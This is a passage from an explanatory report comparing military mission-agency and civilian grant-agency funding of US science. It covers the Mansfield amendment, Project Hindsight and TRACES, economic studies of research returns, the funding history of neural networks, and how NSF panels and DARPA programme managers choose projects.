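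| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

Officials within a single service disagreed too. Of 200 Navy projects in general physics, the scientific officers closest to the work disqualified five, and their superiors raised the number to 47. In the Air Force, a review team rejected 88 astronomy projects, but a senior official restored 73 of them.

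Some of the rejected projects were easy to criticise. The Navy had spent 14 years and $256,000 on preventing tooth decay, and the Air Force had spent $102,000 on the migration of whistling swans, hoping to prevent collisions with aircraft. But the Navy also dropped radio observations of the stars, on which it had spent about $4.6 million, and the Air Force rejected 26 of the 27 projects in its nuclear physics programme.

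Officials told the GAO that the right phrases could make nearly any project relevant to a military mission. The Navy gave its reviewers a category for projects whose title or stated purpose didn't show military relevance but could be reworded to do so. ARPA had a $9.6 million project, already under way, to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists. It justified the project partly by suggesting that the tools might explain why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War had shot down so many aircraft. The GAO thought the project might suit the NSF better.

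The 434 disqualified projects were therefore the ones officials could not, or would not, defend in the required language, so we can't use them to measure how much military research was actually irrelevant.

*Man and Machine* (2013) blames the amendment for a change in AI research, saying ARPA came under pressure to fund specific projects, such as autonomous tanks, instead of open-ended exploration. But ARPA did not disqualify any projects, and its director told Congress that he had begun in late 1967 to steer its research towards defence. The amendment mainly made him put each project's relevance in writing, so at most it reinforced a change already under way.

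ONR may have changed early as well. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, who had worked there, recalls a congressman announcing that "the honeymoon with basic research is over". She decided to recommend only projects that came with a statement of their relevance to the Navy. Her interviewer dates this to 1968 and connects it with the amendment. Congress did not pass the amendment until late 1969, so either the date is wrong or the pressure on ONR came before the law.

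### What the amendment did to research funding

The strict wording applied to only one year's funds. On 7 October 1970 Congress replaced it with section 204 of *Public Law 91-441*, which required only that research have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, "a potential relationship" to a military function. Members of the House had complained that narrow readings of relevance were hurting basic research. According to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, Mansfield said the new wording was worse than no amendment because it let the Defense Department decide what was useful to it.

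The direct financial effect was small. Only 220 of the disqualified projects involved money for the 1970 financial year, and they accounted for $8.8 million, about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research. The services had already committed most of the $8.8 million, and cancelled plans to spend $2.2 million.

Physicists remember much heavier losses. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of a particle physicist, describes many university groups losing their military contracts and scrambling for money from the NSF and the Atomic Energy Commission. The two accounts are compatible because the losses were concentrated in a few fields. The Navy decided to close its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics just as the Air Force was closing its programme in nuclear physics. The one-year figure also leaves out the support these projects would have received later.

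Gross and colleagues attribute the much larger fall in funding that they studied to broader political pressures, as the amendment alone cannot explain it. Young scientists with Defense Department funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. Some became more likely to patent, but the cuts appear to have reduced science-based innovation in related technologies. In the areas most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on science rose at first and then declined for a long time.

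This is strong evidence that the size of these fields depended on military money. It fits Forman's account and Kevles's equally well, because Gross and colleagues measured people, publications and patents, not the questions scientists chose. The projects the services disqualified fit Forman's account less well, because the military had been paying for particle physics, pure mathematics and radio astronomy for years, and largely dropped particle physics only when Congress insisted on military relevance. Mansfield wanted to limit the military's role in science, but his test would have made the remaining military research more like what Forman described.

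Mansfield also wanted the NSF to take over more basic research, and Congress endorsed this in section 205 of the 1970 Act. The NSF's director, William McElroy, asked for $10 million for new proposals but told Physics Today that projects affected by the amendment would get no special treatment and would have to compete with all the others.

At first the NSF replaced only part of the money physicists had lost. The NSF, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA supplied 99 per cent of federal funding for physics departments. Between 1969 and 1970 the NSF's funding rose by $16.2 million, while funding from the other three fell by a total of $51.3 million.

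The NSF later sought a larger increase. Physics Today's *David sees large increase in university research* reported in April 1971 that the agency wanted to raise its spending on research projects from $175.9 million to $257.8 million in the following year, with $12.8 million of the increase going to laboratories that ARPA had been supporting. The NSF had already taken over the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico and was starting to pay for other telescopes that the Navy and Air Force had supported.

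Moving a laboratory to the NSF did not necessarily reduce military spending on science. Physics Today estimated that giving up ARPA's laboratories and the National Magnet Laboratory would, in principle, free the Defense Department to spend about $15 million on other basic research.

Some scientists also found it harder to get money from the NSF. Young theoretical physicists were at a disadvantage because peer reviewers often gave weight to an applicant's reputation. The NSF was also becoming more interested in practical results. It planned to increase its programme of Research Applied to National Needs, which covered problems such as earthquakes and energy supply, from $34 million to $81 million in one year.

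## Which kind of funding produced more useful results?

Between 1945 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology. In 1965 its managers ordered a full study, Project Hindsight, to find out what the money had achieved. It traced almost none of the advances in new weapons to recent curiosity-driven science. The NSF soon sponsored its own study, TRACES, which found that most of the events behind five major innovations came from curiosity-driven science.

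### Project Hindsight

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 military systems, including the Minuteman missile, a howitzer, a sea mine and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers, mostly from the armed services' own laboratories, compared each system with the one it had replaced and looked for science or technology that the older system lacked. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, then asked that source the same question, and so on until they reached the person who had thought of it. Each team had about three months.

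The teams described 710 "events", each running from a new idea to the first demonstration that it would work. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent, or about 64, as science. In 98 per cent of the scientific events, the scientist had been working on a practical problem he knew about. That leaves one or two events out of 710 in which someone had mainly wanted to extend knowledge.

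Industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion on research over the same period, so the Defense Department expected them to have supplied some 40 per cent of the knowledge used in its weapons, but 95 per cent came from research that the department had supported directly or indirectly. This is only weak evidence that defence research was better value, because torpedo designers naturally draw on torpedo research, and Hindsight did not count the benefits of civilian research, such as new drugs or better crops.

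Hindsight's more useful finding is that military users usually set the problem and researchers usually thought of the answer. The people who needed a solution had defined the problem first in over 85 per cent of the technological events, and the technical initiative came from the group that did the research in about 72 per cent. The report also praised programmes such as NAVAHO, a long-range missile that never entered service, because they gave engineers a specific goal and let them try several ways of reaching it. Later weapons used much of what the engineers learned.

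The report counted every event equally, so a method of welding aluminium counted as much as the transistor. The welding method and a better steel were among only five to seven events needed to make the howitzer light enough for a helicopter to carry and able to fire about 40 per cent further. The report defended equal weights by pointing out that a transistor would be no use in a missile's computer if the other components were still large and leaky. That is true of any one missile, but the transistor went on to change almost every electronic device, so equal weights understate what science contributed.

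In *Project Hindsight*, their 1967 summary for the journal *Science*, Sherwin and Isenson emphasised that better weapons came from combining many innovations, only 10 per cent of which existed when the earlier weapon was designed. If each new system needs dozens of recent small improvements, a count of events will consist mostly of those improvements, however important the older science behind them was.

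The conclusions changed as the study went on. A draft that circulated in 1966 called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". The NSF and the government's Office of Science and Technology objected, and the department rewrote the passage to say that science had contributed most when it was directed at a need. By 1969 the report warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of basic science as a whole. It said it was doubtful that anyone ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. It also said that more than 90 per cent of the contributors it had information on held degrees, so they had learned older science as students.

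### TRACES

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), which the IIT Research Institute in Chicago prepared for the NSF, charted the historical events that led to each of five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramic materials used in electronics) and matrix isolation (a way of trapping unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them).

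TRACES sorted 341 events that led to technological innovations into three classes. About 70 per cent were non-mission research, which sought understanding without regard to its application. About 20 per cent were mission-oriented research, which sought information for a particular application, and about 10 per cent were development and application. Non-mission research was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

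The NSF existed to fund non-mission research, so this result suited it, just as Hindsight's result had suited the Defense Department. The TRACES report compared such research to capital, as Bush had in 1945.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Defense Department | NSF |
| Sample | 20 military systems | Five innovations, mostly civilian |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| Time covered | Mostly after 1945, with some science from 1935 | Several decades before each innovation |
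| How it classed research | By whether the work belonged to an organised programme or answered a known problem | By whether the researcher was seeking knowledge or an application |
| Result | 91% technology, 9% science; under 1% of all events undirected | About 70% non-mission research, 20% mission-oriented research, 10% development |

### Why they disagreed

Hindsight's time window limited how much undirected research it could count. Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Engineers had essentially finished the HOUND DOG missile by 1959, only 14 years after the usual starting date of 1945. The team could count a discovery that needed 20 years to become useful in that missile only by using the looser rule that admitted some science from 1935.

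The two studies also classified research differently. Hindsight called research undirected unless it was clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a mission, while TRACES went by what the researcher was trying to find out. A physicist's work to understand a material the Navy needed, done within a Navy programme, could therefore count as directed in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES. Stokes later put such work in its own category, use-inspired basic research.

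An example shows the two effects separately. Suppose the Army introduces a new night sight in 1965, and historians identify ten events that contributed to it.

| Events | Date | TRACES | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five university studies of light and electrons | 1900–1930 | Non-mission | Too early to count |
| One university study of how electrons leave a new compound, within a Navy programme | 1950 | Non-mission | Directed |
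| Two searches for a more sensitive coating | 1953–1956 | Mission-oriented | Directed |
| Two improvements to the finished tube | 1959–1962 | Development | Technology |

Under the TRACES rules, six of the ten events (60 per cent) are non-mission research. Hindsight counts only the last five events and finds no undirected research among them, so its score is zero. Applying the TRACES definition to those five events would raise the score to one in five (20 per cent), while keeping Hindsight's definition but going back to 1900 would raise it to five in ten (50 per cent). The same night sight can therefore be used to support either sponsor, and in this example the choice of window affects the score more than the choice of definition.

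Looking further back does not necessarily make the comparison fairer, because older science is weaker evidence of whether the next grant will be worth the money. Electronics needed the physics of the 1920s, for example, but a government in 1968 could only fund new research.

The studies also differed in what they tried to explain. Hindsight examined how a weapon became better than its predecessor, while TRACES examined where inventions like the electron microscope came from. Improvements may well depend more on directed work, and new kinds of device more on open-ended research. Hindsight is therefore probably more relevant to a navy that wants a better torpedo in five years than to a government that wants new industries in thirty.

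Both studies started from successes. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) did too. It drew on a later series called Project Hindsight Revisited and examined the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. All three share a weakness with the success stories that Bush's allies collected: they leave out the research that led nowhere. If non-mission research supplied 70 per cent of the events but used 90 per cent of the money, for example, it produced fewer events per dollar than mission research did.

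### What economists have measured

Economists have tried to solve this problem by comparing research that received more money with similar research that received less. But agencies give more money to subjects they think are promising, and those subjects might have done well anyway. A good study therefore needs to look at cases where funding rose or fell for reasons unrelated to how promising the subject seemed.

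In a 2019 paper, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat used chance differences in NIH funding to estimate its effect on patenting by companies. Committees of scientists score grant applications by scientific subject, but separate institutes, mostly organised around diseases, pay for them. Each institute works down its list until its money runs out, so one of two equally good applications may be funded and the other rejected because of how competing applications scored. Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that gained from this luck with similar areas that did not. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. More than half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for.

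This is good evidence that grants chosen by peer review lead to useful inventions, and that it is hard to predict where they will be useful. But patents vary enormously in value, and the study doesn't compare NIH with a mission-model programme.

In a 2023 paper on the mission model in wartime, Daniel Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies that had received OSRD contracts with others that had not. The contracts helped create clusters of invention, with more high-technology companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. OSRD did not choose its contractors at random, so the comparison depends on how well Gross and Sampat allowed for the strengths that the places with contracts already had. The war also gave OSRD impatient users and an enormous budget, which a peacetime agency would not have.

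Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied peacetime defence research, using data on industries across the richer countries and on companies in France. Defence budgets often change for political or military reasons that have little to do with an industry's prospects, so the researchers could use those changes to estimate the effect of government funding. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies increased their own research spending by about 5 to 6 per cent, and productivity rose too. Defence funding therefore seems to increase private research spending rather than replace it. But much of this funding went to companies for weapons development, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a Navy contract with a university mathematician.

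Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that results from a single programme may not represent public research as a whole. A government might publicise its best programme, and an economist might choose to study an unusual one. Two recent papers try to avoid this problem by looking at nearly all federal research.

In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined the budgets of the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, NASA, NIH and the NSF from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes in research funding and read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to learn the reasons for each. They excluded 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as stimulus packages, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years after the rest.

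*The Returns to Government R&D* finds that when an increase in non-defence funding raises the government's stock of research by 1 per cent, business productivity is about 0.2 per cent higher in the long run. Some of that gain comes from new roads, schools and other infrastructure that followed the research spending. Without infrastructure, the direct effect is 0.11 per cent in the December 2025 version, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15. That version estimates the return on non-defence research at 140 to 210 per cent, so an extra dollar in the stock of research adds roughly $1.40 to $2.10 a year to business output. An earlier version gave 150 to 300 per cent, so the estimate is sensitive to method, but even the lowest figure would justify spending a good deal more.

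For defence research, Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate was -0.13, with an interval from -1.20 to 0.04, but their data do not rule out that it is as productive as non-defence research. When they estimated the two kinds together, the interval for defence ran from -0.27 to 0.40, and their estimate for non-defence research, 0.10, lies well inside it.

They also found that companies' own stock of research rose by as much as 85 cents for each extra dollar in the defence stock after about five years, then fell to a similar amount below what it would otherwise have been. The rise agrees with Moretti and colleagues' findings, but the fall suggests that some of the effect Moretti's team measured may be temporary.

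"Non-defence" funding also differs from the grant model, because most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, which had an operational task. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave NASA out, their main estimate hardly changes, but the estimate that separates defence from non-defence research becomes almost useless, with an interval from -2.00, the lowest value they tested, to 0.58.

The two kinds of funding also paid for different work. Up to 32 cents of each additional dollar of non-defence spending went to basic research, while up to 66 cents of each additional dollar of defence spending went to development, some of it secret. Any of these differences could affect the results, so a gap in results wouldn't by itself show whether an agency or a scientist should choose the topic.

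The other broad study, by Arnaud Dyèvre (2024), matches companies to the patents behind their products. Fieldhouse and Mertens summarise it as finding that the decline in government research explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the war. This supports more public research of some kind.

Two papers from 2025 bear slightly more directly on the choice between models. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley found that NASA's spending during the race to the Moon produced lasting growth in local manufacturing, but the gains were about as large as those from other government spending. Gazzani and colleagues examined patents that private companies own but the government helped fund. Fieldhouse and Mertens report that the benefits to other inventors were greatest for work funded by NIH and the NSF, followed by the Department of Energy and then NASA.

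That ranking favours the agencies closest to the grant model. But NIH mostly funds medicine and NASA mostly funds space technology, and companies may find it easier to build on a discovery in biology than on a rocket part.

| Study | Funding it examined | What it can say about the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | NIH grants | Measures the grant model only |
| Gross and Sampat | Wartime OSRD contracts | Measures the mission model only |
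| Moretti and colleagues | Defence research in several countries | Measures the mission model only |
| Kantor and Whalley | NASA's Moon programme | Measures the mission model only |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Defence and non-defence research | Compares two groups, but the non-defence group includes NASA |
| Dyèvre | Federal research as a whole | Does not separate the models |
| Gazzani and colleagues | Patents supported by different civilian agencies | Comes closest to a comparison, but the agencies fund different fields |

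None of these studies compares similar projects in the same field, some funded by a Navy officer and others by an NSF panel. The evidence that publicly funded research produces useful results is strong for grants and reasonably good for missions, but the evidence that one produces more useful results than the other is poor.

### Neural networks

The history of neural networks covers a longer period than any of these studies and includes both kinds of patron. A neural network learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Most of today's frontier models are neural networks, but for decades most AI researchers thought the approach was a dead end.

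The Office of Naval Research (ONR) paid for one of the first neural networks, the perceptron. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed it in the late 1950s. It multiplied each input by a number called a weight, added the results, and output "yes" if the total passed a threshold. Whenever the output was wrong, it changed its weights. In July 1958 the Navy showed reporters a version running on an IBM computer, which learned after about 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The publicity was ridiculous, but the research was a good example of a mission agency supporting an odd idea with no immediate use.

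ARPA became the larger patron of AI in the 1960s, and it mostly backed a rival approach, in which programmers wrote rules for manipulating symbols. In 1963 it gave MIT about $2 million to start Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. ARPA's managers chose a few laboratories and largely let the laboratories' leaders decide what to study. This freedom only helped the scientists who ran those laboratories, and they had little interest in neural networks.

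In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain tasks. One such task is to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two lights is on. With both lights off, the total is zero and the answer must be "no", so the threshold cannot be below zero. Either light alone must produce a "yes", so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds it, and the network wrongly answers "yes" when both lights are on.

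A network with an extra layer of units can solve the problem, but nobody then had a reliable and widely known way to train one. Minsky and Papert suspected, without proof, that larger networks would be just as disappointing. They were wrong, but by then there was little money for anyone who wanted to show it.

The 1970s were hard for the rest of AI too. ARPA, by then called DARPA, had turned towards defence, and in 1976 it ended a large speech-understanding programme without funding a successor. In Britain, the Science Research Council, a civilian agency that gave grants, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. His 1973 report was so critical that most British universities lost their AI funding. An unfashionable subject was evidently no safer with a civilian grant agency than with a military agency.

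Geoffrey Hinton was a graduate student at Edinburgh at the time, working on neural networks against his supervisor's advice. He later joined a group of psychologists around David Rumelhart in San Diego. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper that made backpropagation widely known. This method works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight in each layer contributed, then corrects each weight slightly. It can train the larger networks that Rosenblatt could not.

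The paper acknowledged support from ONR, which had paid for the perceptron nearly thirty years earlier, and from the System Development Foundation, a private charity funded by the sale of a company that had written software for the SAGE air-defence system. The acknowledgement did not mention the NSF or DARPA.

Interest grew for a few years, and DARPA started its own neural network programme, but by the late 1990s most researchers had again turned to other methods. Bell Laboratories had meanwhile employed Yann LeCun, whose networks learned to read handwritten numbers on cheques. Hinton had moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him there, and in 2004 it began a small programme that brought him together with LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others who still believed in the approach.

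In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a competition in which programs had five guesses to identify the object in each photograph. Their network failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs, and the runner-up failed on 26.2 per cent. Technology companies soon began to spend far more on neural networks than any of these patrons ever had.

It is hard to credit either model with the success of neural networks. ONR helped at two critical moments, which supports the case for mission agencies that let their staff take risks. But DARPA, also a mission agency, spent most of its money elsewhere, and Britain's civilian council withdrew from much of AI. Neural networks survived largely because their supporters could turn to another patron when one lost interest.

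Project Hindsight had found the same pattern in weapons research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering looked at a sample of important scientific contributions and found that some of the people behind them had left colleagues who doubted their approach and had secured new funding. It concluded that every field needed "a multiplicity of funding sources".

This advice has a drawback, because having several patrons also keeps bad ideas funded, and historians rarely write about the unfashionable fields that deserved to fail. It is also unclear whether more money in the 1970s would have brought success much sooner. Hinton's students needed fast graphics chips and more than a million labelled photographs, and neither existed then.

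The case does show how long research can take to produce useful results. A Hindsight team that examined the winning program of 2012 and looked back only 20 years, to 1992, would have missed both the perceptron and the paper on backpropagation. It would have given the Navy no credit for either.

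## How do review panels and programme managers choose what to fund?

Grant agencies usually use reviewers' scores to help choose projects, while many mission agencies rely more on one manager's judgement. Researchers have tested parts of both methods, though mostly outside the NSF and DARPA. A hypothetical proposal shows how the two methods work.

A physicist wants to measure motion with a cloud of very cold atoms. Such a sensor might one day guide an aircraft without satellites, but for now it fills a laboratory bench, and vibration ruins the measurement. She thinks she has found a way to cancel the vibration, and she needs $1 million over four years to try it.

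### The proposal at the NSF

The physicist finds an NSF programme that covers atomic physics and sends in about 15 pages describing her experiment, along with a budget. She has chosen the question herself. A programme officer, the NSF employee who runs the programme, checks that the application is complete and looks for reviewers, mostly university scientists, who know the field and have no conflict of interest.

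NSF reviewers apply two criteria. "Intellectual merit" is the proposal's potential to advance knowledge, and "broader impacts" are its potential benefits to society, such as trained students or a useful device. In survey results the National Science Board published in 2025, 61 per cent of the NSF staff surveyed gave more weight to intellectual merit, 34 per cent weighed the two equally, and 5 per cent gave more weight to broader impacts. Ninety-six per cent thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53 per cent thought so about broader impacts. Applicants should therefore probably spend most of their 15 pages on intellectual merit.

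At the NSF, each reviewer writes comments and gives a rating from "poor" to "excellent". A panel often meets to compare a batch of proposals, but it only advises. The programme officer decides what to recommend and can depart from the panel's ranking, for example to avoid funding several versions of the same experiment. A more senior official must agree before the NSF makes the award.

The NSF loosened this procedure in a staff memo of 1 December 2025, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025). A 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog, and the agency had fewer people to clear it. By February 2026 it had 65 per cent of the staff it had employed a year earlier, according to Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*. The memo made several changes:

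- Most proposals now need two reviews instead of three, and a member of staff can write one of them if the programme officer cannot find two outsiders.
- Programme officers can recommend an award without a panel discussion if the written reviews support it.
- Panellists can no longer insist on discussing a proposal that the officer has set aside.

With fewer reviews, each one has more effect on the average score. If two reviewers give the physicist 5 out of 5 and a third gives her 2, she averages 4. If the NSF asks only the third reviewer and one of the others, she averages 3.5. The programme officer can still overrule the scores, and FASEB notes that the NSF's biology directorate sends proposals with variable scores to a panel discussion. The changes therefore move some power from reviewers to staff.

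The NSF funded 26 per cent of proposals in the 2021 financial year and 28 per cent the year before, according to NISO's *Recent Trends in National Science Foundation Awards* (2023). Agarwal's *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that one university told the Association of American Universities its successful proposals had taken an average of 395 days, though the wait may be shorter at other universities.

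If the physicist wins the grant, she reports on her progress every year and can change her method as she learns. The NSF has traditionally let grants continue despite disappointing results, although the government has cancelled many research grants for other reasons since January 2025.

### The same idea at DARPA

The government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It has about 100 programme managers, who come from universities, companies and the armed services and usually stay for three to five years. The physicist will have trouble getting money unless one of these managers is interested in her kind of problem.

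Suppose one manager wants aircraft to navigate without satellites. He first has to persuade DARPA's leaders to pay for a programme. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency from 1975 to 1977, left a list of questions that managers still have to answer:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
3. What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will work?
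4. Who cares, and what difference will it make if you succeed?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much will it cost, and how long will it take?
7. What tests, midway and at the end, will show whether it is working?

The manager might answer the first question by saying that he wants an aircraft to fly for ten hours without satellites and track its position to within 100 metres. His answer to the second would be that errors in existing instruments build up during the flight. To answer these questions, he has to decide what would count as success before anyone spends the money. They suit the physicist's original project less well, because she wanted to learn whether her method worked at all.

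If DARPA approves the programme, it publishes a call that sets the goal and invites different ways of reaching it. The physicist can propose using her cold atoms, and a company can propose something else. Evaluators judge the proposals on their technical merit, their value to DARPA's mission and their cost. The manager does not have to fund the proposals with the highest average scores. He can choose several competing approaches, or ask the physicist to work with a company that makes small lasers.

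DARPA then pays for the work in phases. The sensor might have to work on a shaking table after 18 months, in a van after three years and in an aircraft after that. If the physicist misses a milestone, the manager can end her contract and give the money to a rival team. If she had discovered something surprising about why the atoms didn't behave as expected, an NSF grant would have left her free to pursue it.

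The manager's short term gives him a reason to hurry and brings people with new ideas into the agency. But he may leave before the aircraft test, and his successor may care more about something else.

### When the average picks the wrong project

Suppose a funder has $1 million left and must choose between two proposals that each cost $1 million. One would make the existing sensor slightly more accurate. The other is the physicist's plan to cancel vibration. Five reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 5.

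| Proposal | Scores | Average | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate sensor | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 80% | $3 million | $2.4 million |
| Vibration cancelling | 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 | 3.8 | 10% | $60 million | $6 million |

A funder who follows the reviewers' average chooses the more accurate sensor and gives up $3.6 million in expected value. Two reviewers disliked the physicist's plan, and the average does not reflect that it would be worth twenty times as much if it worked.

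A manager who agreed with the three enthusiasts would fund the physicist, but he would be relying on that 10 per cent estimate. If her real chance is 2 per cent, her project is worth $1.2 million, half as much as the safe one. Her project needs at least a 4 per cent chance of success to match it, and nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance before the work begins.

The results are also weak evidence of whether the manager has good judgement. If he backs ten separate projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, all ten will fail about 35 per cent of the time. If each has only a 2 per cent chance, all ten will fail about 82 per cent of the time. Ten failures are therefore some evidence of poor judgement, but a good manager could easily have the same record.

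Milestones can reduce what a programme manager spends on each failed project. Suppose he has $10 million, and each project faces a test after spending $250,000 of its $1 million. If three in ten pass and continue, the average project costs $475,000, so he can start 21 projects instead of ten. At a 10 per cent chance each, he can expect about two successes instead of one. However, this assumes that the test never stops a project that would have succeeded. If it stops half of them, he can expect only about one success. Neural networks, for example, would have failed many such tests in the 1970s.

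A panel can fund contested proposals without relying on a single manager by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket", which lets them fund a proposal the others dislike. Any of the three reviewers who were enthusiastic about the physicist's proposal could have used one on it. Golden tickets would also let a mistaken reviewer fund a bad idea, which is a good reason to give out few of them.

### What studies of selection have found

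In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predict a grant's results. They examined more than 130,000 research grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. After allowing for differences in applicants' records and institutions, they found that grants scored one standard deviation worse (a measure of how widely scores vary) led to about 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that the applicants' past records did not show.

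But Li and Agha could study only funded grants, so they could not tell how the rejected projects would have done. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the roughly 100,000 grants with scores in the best fifth and found that, within that group, scores were poor predictors of which grants would be most productive. This is a serious problem for an agency that can fund only one proposal in five, because it makes its hardest choices among proposals of that quality.

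Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 NIH applications, with several reviewers reading each one. They found no agreement among reviewers about how good any application was. NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the proposals were similar in quality, and reviewers would probably have agreed more about weak ones. Together with the work on scores, this suggests that reviewers can identify a group of good proposals but struggle to rank them. An agency loses little by letting staff choose within that group.

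In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied how funders treat scientists after choosing them. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports biologists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter and pay for a particular project. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on NIH. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier careers most resembled those of the Hughes investigators.

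The Hughes investigators published 39 per cent more papers than expected and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also published about 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited earlier paper. This is what one would expect if freedom encouraged them to take risks.

The difference may partly reflect money. Kratsios puts the Hughes institute's support at roughly $10 million over seven years, or about $1.4 million a year, while a standard NIH grant typically provides $250,000 a year. The institute also chose its scientists carefully, and statistical adjustment cannot fully account for promise that its judges saw but researchers could not measure. Still, the study is a reason to avoid setting milestones too early.

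In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied how the Air Force funds small companies. The Air Force usually asks them for something specific, such as a new coating for aircraft. In 2018 it also began to run "open" competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell and colleagues compared companies that had just won an award with companies that had just missed one, since the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

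Winning an open competition made a company about five percentage points more likely to raise venture capital within two years, and it also raised the company's chances of winning ordinary military contracts. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on either, but it made the company more likely to win another award of the same kind.

This is the best evidence so far that a military agency can get more useful results by letting others propose the topics. The Air Force kept its military purpose and its own evaluators. But the open competitions also attracted younger firms new to military work, and a university physicist might respond differently from a small company with products to sell.

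ARPA-E is the Department of Energy's version of DARPA. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that its programme directors often passed over proposals with higher average scores and tended to choose ones that divided the reviewers. The directors therefore behaved much like the manager in the vibration example. Goldstein and Kearney found no sign that the projects chosen this way did worse than the others, but energy technologies can take decades to reach the market, so any large successes may not have appeared yet.

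Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Díaz Anadón (2020) followed 25 new companies that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These companies later patented more than rejected applicants and other similar companies. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than other clean-energy companies. The sample is small, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that were already inventive.

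### Mission features at the NSF

The NSF created its Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in 2022. The NSF says the directorate aims to get breakthrough technologies to market faster, train workers and build up research in more parts of the country. The directorate has begun to test golden tickets and other alternatives to ordinary peer review.

It has also launched X-Labs, a programme to fund independent research organisations outside universities. Each X-Lab employs a full-time team of scientists and engineers to remove a particular obstacle to research, and the NSF releases money as the team reaches its milestones. Kratsios suggests that an X-Lab could map the brain circuits of small mammals. This would need more engineers than a professor's laboratory could employ, and a company could not sell most of the results.

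Kratsios models X-Labs on "focused research organisations", nonprofit teams that close once they have finished a defined task. Because these teams are temporary, the government can easily stop funding them, which it cannot do with a permanent laboratory. But they may have trouble recruiting people who want a career there.

The National Science Board recommends changing the NSF's ordinary grants too, by inviting more reviewers from industry and venture capital and planning awards across the whole agency to match national priorities, according to the NSF. An investor might be better than a professor at judging whether anyone would buy the physicist's sensor, but would probably know less about whether her atoms will behave as she hopes. If the agency also plans its awards around national priorities, she will need a question that fits one of them. The NSF would still have no operational task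 of its own, but it would make more of the decisions that the grant model leaves to scientists.

### Science: A New Golden Age

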